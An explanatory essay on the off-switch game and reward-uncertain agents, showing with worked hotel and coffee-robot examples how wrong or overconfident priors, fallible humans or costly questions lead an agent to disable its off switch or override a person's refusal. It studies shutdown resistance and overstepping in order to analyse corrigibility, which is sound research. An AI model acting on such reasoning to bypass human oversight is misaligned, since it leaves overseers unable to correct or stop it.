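# When the Prior over Reward Functions Is Wrong: Limits on Safety Guarantees for Reward-Uncertain Agents

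## Reward-uncertain agents and what has been proved about them

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how good they are. In most work in artificial intelligence (AI), designers write down a reward function and the machine looks for the actions that earn the highest score. A reward-uncertain agent is instead designed to maximise a human's reward function without knowing what that function is. It holds a probability distribution over the candidate functions, called the reward prior, and updates that distribution as it observes what the human does.

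The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley made the proposal to address the worry that a capable machine with the wrong objective would have good reason to stop people from switching it off. They proved that a reward-uncertain agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone, but the proof depends heavily on certain conditions.

### Why a fixed reward function is a reason to resist shutdown

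In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell explains the worry with a robot that fetches coffee, following an argument by Stephen Omohundro. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody presses the off switch before then. If nothing else can go wrong, the robot's expected reward is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it a goal of self-preservation, because it can't deliver coffee once it is off.

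In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. Thornley's agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it, and it cares only about what follows, not about the tampering itself. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed to what it expects after a press, it will reliably prevent the pressing, and if its preference is the reverse, it will reliably press the button itself.

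This matters mainly because objectives are hard to write down correctly. If the objective were right, people would rarely want to press the switch. But a vacuum cleaner rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. If its reward function is fixed, it cannot treat an annoyed owner reaching for the switch as a sign that something is wrong with its goal.

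### The assistance game

The formal setting for the alternative is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced as CIRL in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot play the game. Before it begins, a parameter θ, which determines the reward function, is drawn at random from the reward prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, the players observe the state of the world, choose actions, and receive the same payoff, which is the human's reward under θ.

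"Knows" here means only that the human acts as if she had the reward function. Russell compares this to the way people know the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the rule. If the human could write out the reward function, she could program it into the robot directly.

Uncertainty about the reward function changes a robot's behaviour only if the robot can still get evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with nothing more to learn should act on the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, so it behaves exactly like a robot with that average as its fixed reward function.

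Their office-supplies example illustrates this with a human, Harriet, and a robot, Robbie (the names come from Russell's later telling). A paperclip is worth θ to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items, either two of one kind or one of each. Robbie watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Its prior over θ is uniform, with a mean of 1/2. Acting on the prior alone, Robbie would make the mixed batch, because it would expect a value of 50 from that batch and 45 from either batch of 90.

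But Robbie has seen Harriet make two staples, and it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) / P(action)

P(θ) is the prior, and P(action | θ) is the probability that a person with reward parameter θ would do what Harriet just did. P(action) is the average of that probability over the prior. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities, called the posterior, add up to one.

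The term P(action | θ) comes from the human model, which is Robbie's assumption about how a person with a given reward function behaves. Suppose Robbie assumes that Harriet makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when θ is above 2/3. The probability that she makes two staples is then 1 if θ is below 1/3 and 0 otherwise. After Robbie sees her make two staples, his posterior is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 75, against 50 for the mixed batch, so Robbie makes staples.

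Robbie's inference from the same two staples changes under a different human model. If Robbie assumes that Harriet just makes whatever is worth most in her own round, two staples show only that θ is below 1/2, and the posterior average is 1/4. Neither assumption matches the best joint play, in which Harriet makes one of each whenever θ lies between about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49 she loses 0.02 in her own round by doing this (two staples would be worth 1.02), and she accepts the loss because it teaches Robbie something useful. Harriet's teaching and Robbie's learning both follow from the shared payoff, without a separate instruction in the model to do either.

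Real people choose less consistently than any of these versions of Harriet. A common model therefore treats the person as noisily rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often than worse ones, with some rate of error.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to a single decision. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot has only a belief about U. It moves first and has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has value zero.

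| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot can gain by waiting only if the human's decision to press the off switch depends on U. Suppose the press were independent of U, and the robot escaped it with probability p. Waiting would then be worth p × E[U], where E[U] is the average of U under the robot's belief. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Since p × E[U] never exceeds the larger of those two, the robot would not gain by waiting.

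Now let the human be rational, in the narrow sense that she allows the action when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. Write Δ for the robot's incentive to wait, meaning the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the other two moves. Theorem 1 of the paper is that, with a rational human,

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) } ≥ 0,

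and that Δ is strictly above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0.

In the proof, G (for gain) is the chance that the action is good times its average value when it is good. L (for loss) is the chance that the action is bad times its average harm, counted as a positive number. Acting is worth G − L, because it includes both the good and the bad cases. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth G.

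If G is at least as large as L, the best alternative to waiting is acting, and waiting beats it by G − (G − L), which is L. If G is smaller than L, the best alternative is switching off, and waiting beats it by G. Either way, Δ is the smaller of G and L. Neither G nor L can be negative, and both are positive when the robot's belief puts some probability on each side of zero.

A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good still has a small L, and so a small positive reason to wait. That reason disappears only if the robot is certain of U, as a machine with a fixed reward function is. One of the two products is then zero, so Δ is zero and the robot is indifferent between waiting and its best alternative. Any expectation that the human will err makes it prefer not to wait.

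### The hotel example

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, illustrates the theorem with a numerical example. Robbie, Harriet's personal assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for her. It doesn't know whether she will like the hotel enough to justify the price, and its belief about the net value to her is uniform from −40 to 60.

Booking at once has an expected value of 10, the midpoint of the range from −40 to 60. Not booking is worth 0. If those were the only choices, Robbie would book and run a 40 per cent risk of making Harriet unhappy. But Robbie can also explain the plan and wait for her answer. There is a 60 per cent chance that the value is positive and Harriet says yes, in which case the value is uniform from 0 to 60 and averages 30. There is a 40 per cent chance that it is negative and she says no, for a value of 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4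 × 0 = 18.

In the theorem's terms, G is 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8, since the bad cases average −20. The smaller of the two is 8, which equals the margin of asking, worth 18, over acting, worth 10. If the range instead runs from −60 to 40, acting is worth −10, so a Robbie that could not ask would drop the plan. Asking is then worth 0.4 × 40/2 = 8, so the margin is again 8, this time over doing nothing. Deference, which means letting the human's decision stand, can therefore save a good plan as well as stop a bad one.

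Russell also considers a Harriet who dislikes interruptions, so that each question lowers her payoff. In the hotel case, Robbie should ask if the interruption lowers it by less than 8, the expected gain from asking, and book without asking if it lowers it by more. The theorem assumes that asking doesn't lower her payoff.

### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to an older result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. The statistician I. J. Good proved a well-known version in 1967. Suppose an agent can choose among some actions now, or first observe something and then choose among the same actions. Good showed that, by the agent's own estimate, observing first is at least as good as choosing now.

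The action that looks best now will still be available after the observation, whatever the agent observes. The agent's best choice at that point is therefore at least as good as this action by its updated beliefs. Averaged over the possible observations, the value of looking first is at least the value of choosing now, and it is higher if some observation would change the choice.

In the hotel case, the observation is Harriet's answer. If she says yes, Robbie's average rises to 30 and it would book, while if she says no, the average falls to −20 and it would drop the plan. Robbie would make the same decision as Harriet if it knew what she knows, so it loses nothing by letting her decide.

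The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the two results match less closely than they seem to. Good's agent learns and then chooses for itself, whereas an agent that defers learns and then does what the human says. Both take the same action if the human is perfectly rational, but their actions can differ if the human's signals are misleading. Neth also notes that Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observation changes neither its options nor its utilities, and that the agent is certain it will update by the ordinary rules of conditional probability.

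### What kind of guarantee this is

Theorem 1 is about expected values, with G and L averaged over the robot's belief about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume "for now" that this belief equals the distribution from which U is actually drawn, and the two never differ in their model.

Part of the result holds without that equality. If the human is rational in the sense above and the robot waits, she gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. No other move by the robot could have given her more, whatever U is and whatever the robot believed. Russell may have this sort of case in mind when he writes that in some cases such a robot is provably beneficial regardless of the human's actual reward function. But the guarantee applies only if the robot waits, which depends on G and L. A robot that assigns zero probability to U < 0 has L = 0, so it is indifferent between waiting and acting, and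 the theorem does not determine which it does.

The guarantee also requires the human to know whether the action is good for her and to respond accordingly every time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) relaxes this requirement in part by letting the human and the robot have different information. Her decision must also be the robot's only source of evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if there is another source, the robot may do better to disable the switch, learn from that source, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a condition of the result, along with a sufficiently rational human and calibrated uncertainty in the agent. Calibration means that the agent's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, which is a condition on the prior.

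Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, places a similar condition on assistance games in general. A robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to humans "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of reward functions to which the prior gives positive weight.

The prior supplies the weights in every average the robot takes before it has seen anything, including G and L. It is also a factor in Bayes' rule, so it still shapes the robot's beliefs after evidence has come in. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a block-building task that shows how much the prior can matter after evidence. A human wants one of two shapes, and the robot assumes that she places blocks perfectly, as if she were working alone. Only a block at the side works for the first shape. For the second, the side and top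 are equally good, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. She places a block at the side. If the robot began with probability 1/2 on the first shape, it now has 2/3 and helps her build it. If it began with 1/4, it now has only 2/5 and finishes the second shape.

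## What it means for a reward prior to be wrong

An assistance game draws the human's reward function from the reward prior, so the prior cannot be wrong within the model. In practice, a designer has to supply the prior, and it may not match the person the robot serves.

### Two expectations

Suppose Robbie can book Harriet a hotel on a busy square and has no way to ask her first. If she likes lively places, the booking is worth 20 to her. If she is a light sleeper, it is worth −60. Robbie assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the first possibility and 10 per cent to the second. The booking then has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 12, so Robbie books.

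Harriet is in fact a light sleeper, so she gets −60. Robbie made no mistake in its arithmetic. The 12 is the expected payoff under Robbie's prior, while the −60 is Harriet's actual payoff. If Robbie served many customers and half of them were light sleepers, the average payoff would be 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −20 per booking. Similarly, G and L in the off-switch theorem determine what the robot has reason to do, but we can use them to predict what people will get on average only if the prior matches the facts.

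In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a game in which a sign error makes some robots' reward prior wrong. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. That robot values the risky action at 28 on average, but the true average is −24. It also ignores the human's advice, because its formula ranks the risky action above the safe one whatever θ is. In 5 per cent of all games, the robot is faulty and θ = 1. Each of these games yields −50, so together they contribute −2.5 to the average. No game yields more than 2, so the average over all games is negative however well the human plays.

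### Omitted, underweighted and overconfident

A prior omits the true reward function if that function lies outside the prior's support. If Robbie's only candidates are that Harriet "likes lively places" and "doesn't mind noise either way", the possibility that she is a light sleeper has probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a likelihood, so that probability stays zero whatever Harriet does. Carey's sign error has the same effect when θ = 1, because the faulty robot's candidates value the risky action at 2 or 54 and the true value is −50. Often the true reward function is omitted because it depends on a feature, such as noise, that none of the candidates takes into account.

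*Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) uses this definition for an agent learning the rewards of its actions, calling a prior misspecified if the true reward distribution is not in its support. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) likewise allows the true parameter to lie outside the agent's candidate set. With a continuous prior, a value can be in the support even though its probability is zero. Robbie's uniform prior over the value of a paperclip gives probability zero to every exact value, including 0.49, but it would be odd to say that the prior omits 0.49. By the usual convention, a value is in the support if every interval around it, however small, has positive probability.

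A reward is underweighted when it is in the prior's support but has too little probability. Suppose Harriet frowns at a photo of the square, and a light sleeper is four times as likely to frown as somebody who likes lively places. Robbie raises its probability that Harriet is a light sleeper from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. The booking now has an expected value of about −5, so Robbie drops it. If Robbie had started from 1 per cent, the same frown would have raised the probability to only about 4 per cent, and Robbie would still have booked.

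A prior can also be too narrow, which makes the agent overconfident. In the earlier hotel case, Robbie's belief about the value to Harriet was uniform from −40 to 60. A belief that is uniform from −5 to 25 has the same mean of 10, but it puts the chance of a bad stay at about 17 per cent instead of 40 and rules out any value below −5. A narrow prior always omits or underweights something at the edges, but it is worth naming separately because its mean can be exactly right and the fault may not show in any one case. If the hotel is really worth 12 to Harriet, the narrow prior does no harm. The error appears over many bookings, when more than 17 per cent go badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers against both overconfidence, which makes an agent hard to correct, and underconfidence, which makes it ineffective.

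### Preferences that no candidate can express

All of this assumes that a true reward function exists, which some philosophers doubt. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Sartre's story of a student who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother, and who finds neither option better. The options aren't equal either. If they were, learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought would make joining the better option, but he is as torn as before. Wang calls such options incommensurable.

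No reward function can represent the student's preferences. It would have to give the two options the same number and the improved option a higher one. Spreading probability over many reward functions doesn't help, because a robot with nothing more to learn acts on their average, which also ranks every pair of options.

Some evidence suggests that real preferences have gaps of this kind. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites an experiment in which 48 per cent of 104 people picked a certain option when asked to choose between two. Only 12 per cent of another 170 favoured it under a matching procedure, which infers the preference from the value that would make the two options equal. People may have had no settled preference to report, or they may have had one that one of the procedures distorted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites more recent experiments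 that found incomplete preferences, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person with two utility functions who has to choose between options she can't compare. She weighs the two functions against each other, but the weights vary a little each time, so her answers sometimes reverse. A robot that assumes she has a single reward function will misread these reversals as mistakes.

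Preferences also change, and the robot may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who wants never to see conspiracy theories but will want to see them always if the system shows him some. No policy is best under both of these reward functions. A prior could include both, but they aren't competing guesses about one fact, because the system's actions determine which one Bob has at a given time. If the system scores every step by what Bob wants at that step, showing him the material gives a reward of −100 the first time and +100 each time afterwards, so over more than two steps it scores highest by changing his preferences.

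Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the general objection using Isaiah Berlin's argument that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure. On this view, there are no right weights to discover. A robot with a prior over utility functions can be uncertain about which one Harriet has, but it assigns probability 1 to her having one, which would be a mistake if Berlin is right.

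Wang mentions a minority view that hard choices are hard only because we are ignorant of something. If so, the ordinary errors of omission and weight cover them. Richer candidates would also help, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests rewards with several components, or utilities given as intervals. Spizzirri replies that the robot still has to do one thing, so it must adopt an unstated weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask. That seems right, but an arbitrary pick is often fine, as in Wang's example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. The objection is serious for choices like the student's, where a robot with a complete ranking would settle something that the person ought to settle.

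### Errors that lie elsewhere

A single wrong reward function is mathematically the limit of a narrow prior, with all the weight on one candidate. But a robot with only that function is not a reward-uncertain agent, so theorems about the benefits of uncertainty don't apply to it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes such a robot, which drives into lava because its designer's reward function left lava out. The paper proposes treating the designer's function as evidence about the true one and inferring a distribution, which can then have any of the errors above.

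A wrong human model is an error in the other factor of Bayes' rule, P(action | θ). In the office-supplies game, changing only the human model changed what Robbie inferred from Harriet's staples. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of such errors. A wrong human model misleads the robot when it interprets or predicts behaviour, whereas a wrong prior can mislead it even when it has nobody to observe.

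The computation can also be wrong even when the prior and the human model are right. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's utility function from 30 noisy comparisons, varying how the robot approximated its posterior. The version that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred to the human. Three versions that kept some measure of uncertainty made broadly similar decisions to one another. A designer who saw the first robot refuse to defer might blame its prior, even though the approximation had removed the uncertainty.

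### What a correct prior would be

For a product with many customers, the prior should match how often each reward function occurs among them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who knows from market research how an action's value varies across customers. In their simulations, the robot produces the most value on average when its belief is exactly as spread out as the true Bayesian posterior.

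Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, put a bound on the cost of missing this target. They use "misspecified" more broadly, for any prior that differs from the one that generates the cases. Their main example is Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior at each step and acts as if it were true. Compared with the same agent running on the true prior, it loses at most

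2 × H² × TV × B

in expected total reward. H is the number of steps, B is the largest possible gap between the best and worst actions, and TV (total variation) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event.

Suppose one customer in a hundred is a light sleeper, and the prior leaves light sleepers out but is otherwise right. TV is then 0.01. With B equal to 1, the bound over five steps is 0.5, out of a possible 5. Over fifty steps it is 50, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is also an average over customers under the true frequencies, so it can be small even if every light sleeper fares very badly.

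There is no frequency to compare with a prior about Harriet alone or about humanity as a whole, because each is a single case. Two careful designers with the same information might assign probabilities of 10 and 30 per cent to Harriet being a light sleeper, and no fact about her would show that either number was correct. The designers can still check whether their probabilities are calibrated over many similar judgements, but somebody has to decide which judgements count as similar.

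Omission, by contrast, is a matter of fact, even if nobody can check it. Whether the prior gives the truth zero weight depends only on whether Harriet sleeps badly in noise and whether the support includes a reward function like that. For a single person, "too little weight" is best understood as a weight so low that the evidence the robot will get before it acts can't make up for it. In the frown example, 10 per cent was enough and 1 per cent was not.

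*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives a practical standard for a reward prior that doesn't depend on frequencies. The prior should give the true reward function high probability, other things equal, and its support should include the plausible compromises between conflicting sources. If one source suggests that a traveller cares mostly about the price of a flight and another suggests that she cares mostly about the time, the assistant should give some probability to every trade-off in between and ask her before it books.

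### Omissions that do no harm

The true reward function can be missing from the list without any loss to the human. Suppose the list contains a function R and the true function is 10 × R. Both functions rank all options, and all gambles over those options, the same way, so a robot that optimises R also optimises 10 × R.

The scale of each candidate reward function matters while the robot is still averaging over the candidates. Say one candidate values a town hotel at 1 and a beach hotel at 0, another values them at 0 and 2, and each has probability 1/2. The beach hotel then has the higher expected reward, 1 against 0.5. If the designer had multiplied the first candidate by 10, the town hotel would have had the higher expected reward, 5 against 1. Under the usual model of noisy rationality, larger rewards also imply that the person makes fewer mistakes, so the scale affects what the robot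 learns from her. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem in one of its models by fixing a common scale, on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best.

A near miss does little harm either. Let R be the true reward function and S a listed one, and suppose that they differ by at most e on every outcome. Let a be the best outcome under R, and b the one that the robot picks because it is best under S. Then

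R(b) ≥ S(b) − e ≥ S(a) − e ≥ R(a) − 2e.

The outer steps hold because R and S never differ by more than e, and the middle step holds because b is at least as good as a under S. So the human loses at most 2e. The loss can reach 2e. If two hotels are really worth 31 and 29 and S puts both at 30, then e is 1, and the human loses 2 if the robot picks the worse one. The same bound holds for gambles, because the expected values of R and S also differ by at most e. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves bounds of this sort for agents that act over many steps. The 2e bound assumes that the robot has settled on S and does not show that evidence would lead it there.

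The words "on every outcome" are essential. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, where the trains crash if both switches turn.

| Outcome | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

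The agent values three of the four outcomes correctly, but it still chooses the crash. Here e is 1, so the bound allows a loss of 2, which is more than the whole scale. Cross and colleagues prove that this problem is general when there are finitely many outcomes and people regard none of them as perfect. In that case, any test that lets the agent be wrong about even one outcome will pass some agent that, with enough power to optimise, brings about the worst outcome.

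## How the prior decides whether the agent defers

In the exact setting of the off-switch theorem, Harriet always answers correctly and asking has no downside. Waiting is then at least as good for her as acting, whatever the value of U, so even a wrong prior can't make waiting look worse.

The worst a prior can do here is make the agent indifferent between deferring and not deferring, which happens when it gives no weight to bad outcomes. Almost any other consideration will then break the tie. Benavoli and colleagues show that if communication reduces utility at all, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities always avoids her supervision, even when she is perfectly rational. In their model, the robot is also right about her utilities because both players know the prior. But they note that their basic results depend only on the robot's certainty, so the results would also apply to a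 robot that was certain and wrong.

### Two thresholds

Suppose first that Harriet's answer is wrong with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. As before, G is the expected gain from the good cases and L the expected loss from the bad ones, and G is larger than L, so that a robot which could not ask would act. If Robbie waits, Harriet allows a good action with probability 1 − e and lets a bad one through with probability e. Waiting is then worth (1 − e)G − eL, and acting is worth G − L. The difference is

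(1 − e)G − eL − (G − L) = L − e(G + L),

so Robbie defers only when

e < L / (G + L).

(If L is larger than G, the alternative to waiting is dropping the plan, and e has to be below G/(G + L).)

If the answers are reliable but each question reduces the payoff by c, waiting is worth G − c and acting is still worth G − L, so Robbie defers only when L > c. If the answers are unreliable and each question also reduces the payoff by c, the condition is L − e(G + L) > c.

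The robot's prior determines G and L, and changing the prior can shift both thresholds substantially. The table gives them for four uniform beliefs about the value of a hotel booking.

| Belief about the value | G | L | Robbie asks if the error rate is below | Robbie asks if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 30.8% | 8 |
| −5 to 25 | 10.4 | 0.42 | 3.8% | 0.42 |
| −30 to 70 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 15.5% | 4.5 |
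| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.5 |

The first two beliefs are the correct and overconfident priors from the earlier hotel case. The overconfident Robbie would give up at most 0.42 for an answer that is really worth 8.

The error rate e is also a belief of the robot's, and it may differ from how often Harriet actually errs. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, observe that a robot will defer to a fallible human as long as it thinks she is infallible. A designer could therefore build the robot to assume that e is zero, but if Harriet approved a harmful plan by mistake, the robot would conclude that she wanted the harm. Neth adds that a robot that can't conceive of people sending misleading signals would be bad at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

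### A confident robot and a fallible human

The last row of the table is Neth's own example. Robbie is 90 per cent sure that Harriet would like the hotel, and booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking would be worth 40.5 if her answers were perfectly reliable, so Robbie can gain only 0.5 by asking, and an error rate above about 1.2 per cent makes asking worse than booking. Such errors could come from a bad phone line, or from Harriet lying to Robbie or to herself about what she wants. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident prior will stop the robot from deferring.

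Robbie could instead listen to Harriet's answer and then decide for itself, as the agent in Good's theorem does, but this doesn't help her. Neth finds that, with an error rate of 2 per cent, hearing the answer first is worth exactly 40, the same as not asking, because Robbie would book the hotel whatever she said. If she says no, Robbie is about 84 per cent sure, by Bayes' rule, that she really doesn't want the hotel. It books anyway because, under its prior, the good cases average 45 and the bad ones only −5, so booking has an expected value of about 2.8.

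Whether this is sensible depends on whether the prior is right. Suppose it is wrong, the true values range from −30 to 70, and 5 per cent of answers are wrong.

| Robbie's choice | Expected value under Robbie's prior | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 40 | 20 |
| Ask and do what Harriet says | 38.45 | 23.05 |

Robbie books without asking. It calculates that this will leave Harriet 1.55 better off, but on average it leaves her 3.05 worse off. A robot with the true spread as its prior would have asked, since 5 per cent is well below its threshold of 15.5 per cent.

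The opposite mistake does less harm here. If Robbie believes −30 to 70 and the truth is −10 to 90, it asks when it should have booked, and Harriet loses 1.55. In general, asking when the robot should have acted loses at most eG, the value of the good plans she blocks by mistake. Acting when it should have asked can lose nearly as much as (1 − e)L, where L is the true value and may be enormous if the prior leaves out a disaster.

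Raising the stakes affects the two thresholds differently. Multiplying every value in the hotel example by 1,000 makes L a thousand times larger but leaves L/(G + L) unchanged. So for a very important decision, the cost of asking hardly matters, but doubts about the human's judgement matter as much as they did in the hotel example. Neth illustrates this with a case from Russell where a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough in the plan and has some doubt about whether asking would reveal what people really want, it goes ahead without asking.

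### Small questions and large plans

A designer could try to keep e low by having the robot ask only simple questions. Freedman and Gleave consider this for a robot that proposes whole plans, with branches for different events. They argue that people make more mistakes judging longer plans, which makes the robot more willing to disregard a shutdown command. (A game with many rounds also gives the robot a reason to stay on and keep learning.) If the robot proposes one small step at a time, Harriet can judge each step accurately, but the number of questions grows with the number of steps.

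Meeting one threshold can therefore make it harder to meet the other. A large plan may fail the test on e because Harriet can't evaluate it properly. A small step may fail the test on c because so little can go wrong that L is less than the burden of a question. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion, and they conclude that nobody would want one. In a comment on the post, Gleave prefers an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, so long as its uncertainty is calibrated. That is reasonable, but when the assistant asks then depends on its prior.

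Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a human who values her supervisory role should not penalise messages. A designer could follow this advice by setting c, the penalty for questions, to zero in the robot's reward function. The questions would still take Harriet's time, and the threshold for e would be as sensitive to the prior as before.

### Mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals

A single error rate is a simplification, because Harriet might often refuse things she would have enjoyed but rarely approve things she would hate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for this. It also lets the robot have any belief about U, whereas part of the original analysis assumed a normal distribution. In this model, the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value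 if bad, and the probability that the human answers correctly in each of the two cases.

Write p for the probability that she allows a good action and q for the probability that she blocks a bad one. Waiting is then worth pG − (1 − q)L, and the robot prefers acting to waiting when

(1 − p)G > qL.

The left side is the value of the good plans that she would block by mistake, and the right side is the harm that she would prevent. (The paper's corollary contains a misprint that makes its condition impossible to satisfy, but this version follows from the expected values in the proof.)

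For a confident robot, mistaken refusals matter far more than mistaken approvals. Under Neth's prior, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. If Harriet never refuses a good hotel but fails to catch half of the bad ones, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.25, so Robbie asks. If she catches every bad hotel but refuses 2 per cent of the good ones, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.5, so Robbie books without asking. It stops deferring because it doesn't trust her refusals, even though the design is meant to make it respect an off switch.

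Wängberg and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes as a rational agent who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Benavoli and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to treat irrational people as minimising their own utility. The objection hardly affects the formula, because someone with only two options who picks the wrong one has picked the one with lower utility.

A more serious limitation is that the five numbers don't show whether Harriet errs more when less is at stake. Suppose a good action is worth either 1 or 100 with equal probability, and she wrongly refuses it whenever it is worth 1. Good actions are worth 50.5 on average and she allows half of them, so the formula puts the value of waiting at about 25. The true figure is 50, because the actions she refuses are worth only 1 each. The five numbers are enough only if, among good actions and among bad ones, the chance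 of a mistake is unrelated to the size of U.

### When people err mostly on small matters

Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deals with a noisily rational human, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how noisy she is. With β at 5, she allows an action worth 5 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth 20 about 98 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows her answers approach coin tosses.

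The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value. C is the event that she corrects the robot by overriding what it would have done by itself. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on U. The second term is what it would expect to lose if corrections occurred independently of U.

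The proof uses a standard property of normal distributions, that E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]. The left side is the value of waiting, since the robot gets U when she allows the action and 0 otherwise. If μ is positive, the alternative is acting, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of waiting leaves σ² × E[π′(U)] − μ × (1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, and a correction means she lets the action go ahead.

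Suppose μ is 10 and β is 5. If σ is 5, the first term is about 0.6 and the second about 1.6, so the robot acts without waiting. If σ is 20, the terms are about 6.6 and 3.2, so it waits. In both cases the robot expects the action to be worth 10 and has the same model of the human. If the true σ is 20 but the robot believes it is 5, the human loses about 3.3 per decision, even though the robot has the correct mean.

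When μ is zero, the second term disappears and waiting is best, however noisy the human's decisions are. When μ is negative, a robot that doesn't wait switches itself off. A prior that is too pessimistic therefore stops the robot from carrying out some good plans, but it doesn't lead the robot to override anyone.

A designer could make the robot wait more often by giving it a larger σ than the evidence supports, but the robot would then produce less value. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

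### Should a robot always defer?

A robot that ignores an unreliable human may be doing the right thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

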